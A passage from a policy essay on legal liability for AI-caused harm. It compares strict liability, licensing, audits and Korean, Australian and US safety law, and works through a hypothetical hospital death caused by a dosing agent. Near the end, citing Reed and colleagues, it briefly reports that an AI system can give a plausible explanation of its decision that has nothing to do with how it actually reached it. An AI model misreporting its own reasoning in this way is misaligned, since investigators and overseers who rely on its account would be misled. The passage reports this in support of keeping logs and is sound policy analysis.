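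Diamantis and Slabe worry that liability without fault would discourage useful work, and Diamantis adds that it could put American companies behind foreign competitors. Slabe contrasts AI with transporting nuclear waste, which serves a single purpose, so society loses little if the law deters some of it. Tsetis replies that personal responsibility helped his company win customers' trust. Customers may reward safety they can see, but they can't inspect a test environment, so a developer would not necessarily gain enough trust to make up for delaying a model. A defence for careful companies would address the objection better, if executives believed courts would apply it accurately.

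Political misuse may be harder to prevent. Baker doesn't trust the current US Department of Justice to act in the public interest, and predicts that after a major incident it would most likely prosecute in the hope of a payoff for dropping the case. He would rely on the states instead. But most state attorneys general are elected, and prosecuting an unpopular technology company could help them win votes.

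Slabe's offence could be especially easy to misuse, because once prosecutors had shown that an AI system caused serious harm, the company would have to prove that it was not guilty of neglect. An accusation alone can also do damage. Saunders warns that being accused of failing to prevent fraud can hurt investors' trust in a company even if its defence succeeds. One safeguard would be to let prosecutors bring a case only after an independent technical body had found a serious failure. That would slow cases down, and the government might influence who sat on the body.

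The risk of relocation is a weaker objection to fining companies than to imprisoning executives. Britain's fraud offence applies to organisations wherever they are incorporated and, according to the factsheet, can cover foreign employers whose staff target British victims. A country could likewise charge an AI developer for harm on its territory, and a developer that wanted to keep its customers there would have to respond to the charge. An executive abroad is harder to bring to trial, because extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and no country seems to have a crime like those proposed here.

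### Strict civil liability

Governments could also make developers pay for harm without convicting anyone. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that developing the most advanced AI is like keeping wild animals, so developers should pay for the damage their systems cause no matter how careful they were. Slabe finds this attractive as a way to compensate victims but wants criminal law as well, because a civil judgment does not condemn the conduct as wrong.

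*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, an American advocacy group, would make a developer strictly liable if its model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It exempts businesses that deploy these models and voids contracts that make others cover the developer's losses. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the AI had acted on its own.

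Strict civil liability does well on proof and paperwork, because victims would not have to show negligence or a defect and the developer could not win by producing a safety manual. But the bill's thresholds exclude nearly everything that has happened so far, including the shooting in Florida. They would also leave smaller harms to ordinary negligence and product liability law, which van der Merwe and colleagues describe as unsettled for AI. In Europe, politicians have renewed calls for liability rules since the EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

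The biggest limitation, as with fines, is that a company cannot pay more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a model that could cause $100 billion in damage. A $300 million safeguard would reduce the chance of this by one percentage point, which would save society $1 billion on average. It would save the developer only $200 million, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it. Compulsory insurance could help if insurers could cover such large losses. Weil has proposed awarding extra damages after smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes. Executive liability could also help, but only if conviction seemed likely enough to affect executives' decisions.

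### Licences and audits

Van der Merwe and colleagues favour having both regulation and civil liability, but would choose regulation if they had to pick one. A regulator can require safeguards before anyone gets hurt, and under a licensing system it can refuse permission to develop or release a model. Licensing gives executives a reason to care about safety even if they think a disaster is unlikely, because a refusal would immediately cost the company revenue. The evidence on workplace inspections suggests that checks before an accident can work, although an AI model would be much harder to inspect than a scaffold.

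Licensing has its own political risks. A government could withhold a licence to punish a critic without persuading a jury, and Baker doubts that the people now running US government departments would oversee AI well. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that companies may gain too much influence over their regulator, and that rules can fall behind the technology. Independent audits would leave less to the government's discretion. According to Slabe, the FRONTIER Act, a bill recently introduced in the US Congress, would require both audits and incident reports. But if developers choose and pay their auditors, they may prefer auditors who ask for documents and don't examine the systems themselves.

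Audits could also provide the basis for a narrow executive offence. Slabe would accept strict liability for a company that releases a model without a required audit, because this is a regulatory breach that does not depend on anyone's state of mind. Legislators could add a prison term for an executive who knowingly ordered such a release. Prosecutors could bring a case before the model hurt anyone, but they would need the release date, proof that the audit was missing and evidence of who gave the order.

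## Dividing responsibility among AI developers, integrators and deployers

Prosecutors can most easily decide whom to charge when one company trains an AI model, builds it into a product and runs it. More often several companies share that work, and after a death each can blame the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this as one reason to doubt whether existing liability law can cope with AI. Safety law has dealt with a similar problem for decades on building sites, where the owner, the main contractor and several subcontractors may all be working around the person who gets hurt.

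### Several companies on one site

In Korea, when a business contracts out work, Article 5 of the *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* requires its top manager to protect the contractor's workers too, but only if the business is actually responsible for controlling, operating and managing the facility, equipment or place. The older safety law also makes liability depend on control, and two Supreme Court rulings under it suggest what judges look for.

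In the power station case mentioned earlier, a state-owned utility hired a builder to supply and install equipment, and the builder subcontracted the electrical controls. An explosion during a test killed one worker and injured three. The Supreme Court of Korea (2026) set aside the utility's conviction. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, which acted for the defence, the court considered whether the utility had real authority over the hazards, how much influence it used and how expert it was in the work. A company is not responsible merely because it chairs meetings and checks progress, if it has no specialist staff and no contractual authority over the hazards.

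The Supreme Court of Korea (2024) had taken a stricter view of a port authority that contracted out the maintenance of its lock gates. A worker died, and the court allowed the prosecutors' appeal and sent the case back for another hearing. Maintaining the port was part of the authority's own business, so it was harder for the authority to present itself as a mere client. The distinction matters to the people in charge because, under the older law, someone responsible for a contractor's workers can face up to seven years in prison after a death, while a mere client faces only an administrative fine (Shin & Kim).

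This test gives clients a reason to stay ignorant, because a hospital that employs AI specialists and keeps the right to inspect its supplier's system might face a greater risk of criminal liability than one that does neither.

Australian law makes it harder for a company to avoid a safety duty by giving up control. Under Safe Work Australia's *Model WHS Bill* (2025), the template for most of the country's work health and safety statutes, several companies can owe the same duty and none can transfer it to another. Each must fulfil the duty as far as its influence and control allow, including any control it would have had "but for an agreement or arrangement" that purported to remove it. A main contractor therefore can't avoid its duty by signing a contract that forbids it to interfere with the scaffolding.

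The power to stop work can be enough to establish influence over the people doing it. Conventus Law (2016) describes a New South Wales case in which a concrete pump's boom collapsed and seriously injured a subcontractor's employee. The head contractor, Rawson, had a site supervisor who could stop or reject the subcontractor's work, so the court held that Rawson could influence and direct the subcontractor's employees. Rawson itself had raised this point, hoping to show that prosecutors had relied on the wrong part of the statute.

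Companies that share a duty must also consult each other. Safe Work Australia's guidance page *Model WHS Laws* gives a supply chain as an example and warns companies not to assume that someone else will deal with a risk. Mondaq's *Labour hire agencies and employers* reports the first Australian prosecution for failing to consult. A company had placed apprentices with another business without properly checking whether that business had assessed the risks of their work.

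### What each company knows and can change

It is harder to tell who controls an AI system than who controls a scaffold, because the company that knows about a fault is often not the one that can switch the system off.

| Role | What it is best placed to know | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained and tested the model, known failures, complaints from all its customers | The model, its updates and warnings, and who has access |
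| Integrator | How the model behaves when connected to particular tools and data | Permissions, limits, confirmation steps and tests of the whole system |
| Deployer | The task, the people at risk, staffing, and near misses in daily use | Whether to use AI for the task, who monitors it, and when to shut it down |

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why a deployer may not know about a risk. A company earlier in the supply chain may keep the risk confidential, that company may not know about it either, or the risk may arise only when components from several companies interact. The paper proposes that deployers keep the main responsibility, but that regulators take more account of what their suppliers knew and could have prevented. Microsoft, which sells AI to deployers, funded the research.

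Reed and colleagues also cite the view that accountability makes sense only where one company has both knowledge and control. This sensibly protects a company that had neither. But if the law required every defendant to have both, a developer that knew of a fault and a deployer that controlled the off switch could both escape liability. A better rule would require whoever knows of a fault to tell whoever can act on it.

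A developer that runs the model on its own servers can change it overnight or cut off a customer, whereas a scaffold manufacturer can't alter a scaffold after selling it. By the reasoning in Rawson's case, this control counts as some influence over every system that depends on the model. It would be unfair to hold the developer responsible for each customer's choice of task, which it may know nothing about. But it could be reasonable to hold it responsible for leaving a known fault uncorrected, or for releasing an update without telling integrators what had changed, because an update that improves the model on average can still defeat a safeguard that the integrator tested on the previous version.

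Integrators need to do their own testing. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that they depend on the developer's assurances about how a model behaves. Those assurances can't cover tools the developer has never seen.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download the model, alter it and run it on their own computers. The developer can't recall or update those copies, so its most important decisions are what it tests before release and what it tells people about the results. Whoever downloads the model takes over the job of correcting it. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would make developers pay for foreseeable catastrophes caused by open-weight models, including modified versions, for five years after release. That may be reasonable for compensation, but a criminal offence should be narrower because the developer can't stop a stranger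 from removing a safeguard. The offence could still cover a developer that concealed a fault it knew about at release.

A company can also change roles without noticing. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model and connects it to its own drug pumps is an integrator as well as a deployer, and should have the duties of both. Similarly, under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a system takes on the legal duties of its provider, as *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) explains. But *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) rightly argues that a contract naming a customer as the system's owner does not by itself make the customer responsible for layers it can't control.

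When one company develops, integrates and deploys a system, as Uber did in Arizona, it can't blame another company, but its executives can still blame each other. The same duties therefore need to apply to its departments.

### A death in a hospital

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to adjust infusion pump doses. The developer found in testing that the model sometimes misreads a rarely used unit and sets a dose ten times too high, and it listed this fault in the technical notes it gave the integrator. The integrator did not tell the hospital about the fault, and later stopped requiring nurses to confirm large dose changes because customers found the step slow. The hospital then cut the number of staff monitoring patients at night. An order arrived in the rare unit, the agent set the wrong dose, and a patient died before anyone noticed.

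Some invented numbers show how these decisions combine. The hospital receives 100 orders a year in the rare unit, and the agent misreads one in 200. The confirmation step would catch 90% of these errors. A full night staff would catch 80% of the overdoses that reach a patient, but the reduced staff catch only 40%. Every uncaught overdose is fatal.

| Safeguards in place | Average time between deaths |
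|---|---|
| Confirmation step and full staffing | 100 years |
| Confirmation step and reduced staffing | 33 years |
| Full staffing, no confirmation step | 10 years |
| Reduced staffing, no confirmation step | 3 years |

If the integrator assumed that hospitals were fully staffed, it would have expected one death in ten years. If the hospital assumed that a nurse still confirmed large changes, it would have expected one in 33 years. Neither would have expected one every three years, which is why a duty to consult is so important here. The cheapest solution was probably to make the agent refuse orders in the rare unit, which either the developer or the integrator could have done.

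*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the economics of accidents to such cases. Liability should fall on whoever can reduce the harm most cheaply. But if several companies can each reduce it, any company exempt from liability will spend too little on prevention. On that reasoning, the integrator should not be the only defendant just because its decision did the most damage.

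Existing law covers some parts of this case better than others. In Korea, the rule on contracted work does not apply because the patient was not a worker. Prosecutors would have to use the Act's chapter on accidents to the public, which covers defects in products and in public-use facilities, including large hospitals. A pump with the agent built in is probably a product, but it is less clear that understaffing at night is a defect in a facility's management.

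In Australia, a business's general duty includes not putting people other than its workers at risk, so it protects patients. The AI amendment that the NSW Parliament passed in 2026 covers only risks to workers, so it gives patients no further protection. Designers and suppliers of workplace equipment must test it and pass on the results, but under the model law, supplying something means handing over possession. An AI model that stays on the developer's servers may therefore fall outside the supplier's duty, though prosecutors could still rely on the general duty.

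The American food and drug law behind the *Park* doctrine also covers medical devices. The dosing system would probably count as a device and the integrator as its manufacturer. Selling a device without adequate warnings is an offence. The law mostly leaves decisions about treatment and staffing to hospitals and doctors.

The table assumes that legislators have extended the Korean duty to cover patients and AI systems.

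| Legal model | Whom it could reach | What prosecutors must prove | Where blame could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean-style management duty | Each company that controlled the relevant part of the system, and its top executive | The executive knew in outline that safety management was inadequate, and this led to the death | To a company with more control on paper, or to a safety chief with real authority |
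| Australian-style negligence | All three companies and their officers; the nurse, for a breach of a worker's own duty | For manslaughter, negligence of the required degree that caused the death; for the risk offences, only a breach that exposed the patient to risk | To the nurse, or to whichever company left the clearest evidence |
| *Park* doctrine | Mainly the integrator's executives | A violation of device law, and the executive's power to prevent or correct it | To the hospital's decisions about treatment and staffing |
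| Failure to prevent harm | Companies only | The AI system caused harm above the threshold; each company must then prove that its precautions were reasonable | To another company's part of the system |

The failure-to-prevent offence that Slabe proposes would need redrafting for this case. It applies to a company that "developed and deployed" the system, but here one company developed the model and another used it. If selling access counts as deploying, the offence covers the developer but perhaps not the hospital. One death might also fall below the offence's threshold for harm.

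Causation could be the hardest thing to prove. Full staffing would have caught two-thirds of the overdoses that the reduced staff miss, assuming that it would also have caught everything they catch. Even with perfect data, a court could say only that full staffing would probably have saved this patient, which falls short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Queensland's test, under which the conduct must have substantially contributed to the death, would be easier to meet. Australian prosecutors could also charge the hospital's officers with exposing patients to risk, without having to prove that the cuts killed anyone.

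French courts have recently disagreed about a similar chain of events. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. All 228 people on board died. In 2023 a court acquitted Airbus and Air France because it found mistakes but no proof that those mistakes had caused the crash. In May 2026 an appeal court convicted both companies of manslaughter, according to Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026). The appeal court found that Airbus had underestimated the sensor problem and had not properly informed airlines' crews, and that Air France had not prepared its pilots for it. The presiding judge said the lower court had ignored the causal chain in which the pilots acted.

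Airbus was in much the same position as a developer or integrator that gives an inadequate warning, and Air France was in a position like the hospital's. The appeal court convicted both. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports that the convictions came 17 years after the crash and that each company was fined €225,000, the maximum but only a few minutes' revenue. Both companies said they would appeal to France's highest court. The case was against the companies, so it does not show whether their executives could have been convicted.

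### If the developer never passed on the warning

Now suppose the developer knew about the fault but left it out of the technical notes. The integrator's executives would have a better defence, because they had less reason to think the confirmation step was vital. It would not be a complete defence in Australia, where liability depends on what a company ought to have known as well as what it knew. A careful integrator would have tested the dosing system with every unit that hospitals use.

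The developer's position would be much worse, but its chief executive might still escape liability. If a test engineer recorded the fault and no senior person saw the record, a Korean-style duty might not reach the chief executive, because it would require them to know at least in outline that the company was failing to pass on warnings. Australian law requires officers to make sure that the company has a process for receiving and responding to information about hazards, so the lack of one would count against the chief executive. Under a failure-to-prevent offence, the company would find it hard to prove that hiding a known fault was reasonable.

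The *Park* doctrine would change least. If the dosing system lacked an adequate warning, the integrator's executives could face charges even if they did not know about the fault, provided they had the power to find and correct it. That seems harsh when another company concealed the fault. It would be fairer to excuse executives whose company had tested the system properly and asked the developer for its own test results.

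The Australian model law requires a supplier to provide test results with the equipment, but to provide current information afterwards only on request. If a developer discovered the fault six months after the sale, a hospital that had never heard of it would not know to ask. The general duty of care might still require the developer to warn the hospital, but a law for AI should require this explicitly, because developers often learn about failures after release.

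A duty to carry out the necessary tests, like the one Australian designers have, would stop the developer from benefiting from its ignorance if it had never tested the rare unit.

If the hospital had asked the integrator to remove the confirmation step, the hospital's executives would share responsibility for that decision. The request would not be a complete defence for the integrator, which understood the danger better than the hospital did. But if the integrator had agreed only on condition that the hospital kept full night staffing, and had checked that it did, the hospital would bear most of the blame for any later staffing cut.

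### The nurse who could not stop it

Investigators will probably talk to the nurse on duty before any of this reaches court. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people blame the nearest human operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator had little control over. The front of a car crumples to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and often of its designers.

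Flight 447 was one of Elish's main examples years before the appeal court ruled. The pilots made a fatal mistake, but the aircraft made that mistake harder for them to recognise. When the nose rose too far, the computer rejected its own readings and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The appeal judge said that "nothing can be held against" the pilots.

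Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses because of a software error. Its display indicated that no dose had been delivered, so some technicians gave the dose again. Elish suggests that the manufacturer was blamed partly because the technicians had no way to see the fault, and partly because investigators had spent months on the causes before the accidents became widely known. Elish was writing about public perceptions rather than legal liability, and a few well-known accidents can't show how often operators are blamed unfairly. But the Korean trials of site managers and the conviction of Uber's safety driver show that prosecutors often find it easiest to charge the person closest to the accident.

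Suppose one night nurse at the hospital oversees 40 patients, and the agent changes each patient's dose three times an hour. Even if the nurse did nothing else, they would have only 30 seconds to check each of the 120 changes an hour. The hospital could truthfully claim that a human was overseeing the system, but the nurse could not have checked the changes properly. In Australia, the nurse also has a personal duty to take reasonable care of others and could face charges for breaching it.

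Restoring the confirmation step would help only if nurses had time to use it. Reed and colleagues warn that people may stop exercising judgement and just approve whatever an AI system suggests. A nurse who has confirmed 500 correct doses may not look carefully at the next one, so nurses who catch 90% of errors in a trial could catch far fewer after a year. The step would probably work better if the agent asked for confirmation only when a change was unusually large.

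*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it. The main rules for those systems are not yet in force. To exercise that authority, a nurse overseeing such a system needs an off switch, enough time, information about known faults, and permission to stop the system without asking a manager or being punished for a false alarm. An executive who assigns someone to oversee a system without giving them these things should answer for that decision. A nurse who had all of them and ignored a clear alarm could still be at fault.

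### Making the duties enforceable

Each company should name an executive who is responsible for the system's safety and has the power and budget to act. The developer's executive must be able to withdraw a model, the integrator's must be able to delay a release, and the hospital's must be able to refuse a staffing cut or turn the agent off.

Korean courts have been reluctant to let a safety chief replace the chief executive as the person responsible. *중대재해처벌법상 ‘경영책임자등’의 범위에 관한 판례 분석* (2026) examined 53 lower-court judgments up to July 2025 and found no case of this. The first came in December 2025, after a subcontractor's worker died on a lifting platform at a warehouse site. The court acquitted the chief executive because it found that the safety chief was the responsible officer, according to Shin & Kim's *중대재해처벌법 위반사건에서 대표이사가 아닌 안전보건최고책임자(CSO)를 경영책임자로 보아 대표이사에게 무죄를 선고한 첫 판결* (2026). An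 AI law could use the test the Supreme Court later set in the Aricell case, which depends on who has the final say in practice.

The developer should tell integrators and deployers about dangerous faults as it finds them, and hospitals should report near misses to the developer, so that it can spot patterns that no single hospital would see. A duty to warn might lead companies to warn about everything, and a hospital that received 300 warnings a month would miss the important one. The law could require the sender of each serious warning to explain what the recipient should do, and require the recipient to record whether it did so.

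Prosecutors will also need logs from all three companies. The developer may hold the record of which version of the model was running, the integrator the record of the agent's permissions and commands, and the hospital the alarms and staff rotas. The agent's own account of why it chose the dose can't replace these logs because, as Reed and colleagues point out, an AI system can give a plausible explanation that has nothing to do with how it reached its decision. Companies should have to keep the logs for a fixed period, with protection for patients' privacy, even if nothing seems to have gone wrong. A duty that began only when an investigation started would come too late if a company deleted its logs every week.

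Contracts can help by settling in advance who monitors what and who pays compensation, but they should not decide who is guilty of a crime. The Future of Life Institute argues that the largest AI developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller businesses that can't test or repair the model. An AI law could copy the Australian rule that nobody can transfer a safety duty. If the hospital had signed a clause accepting responsibility for checking every dose, it might have to pay more of the compensation to the patient's family. But the clause should not excuse the developer for hiding a fault, or the integrator for removing the step that let a nurse check the dose.
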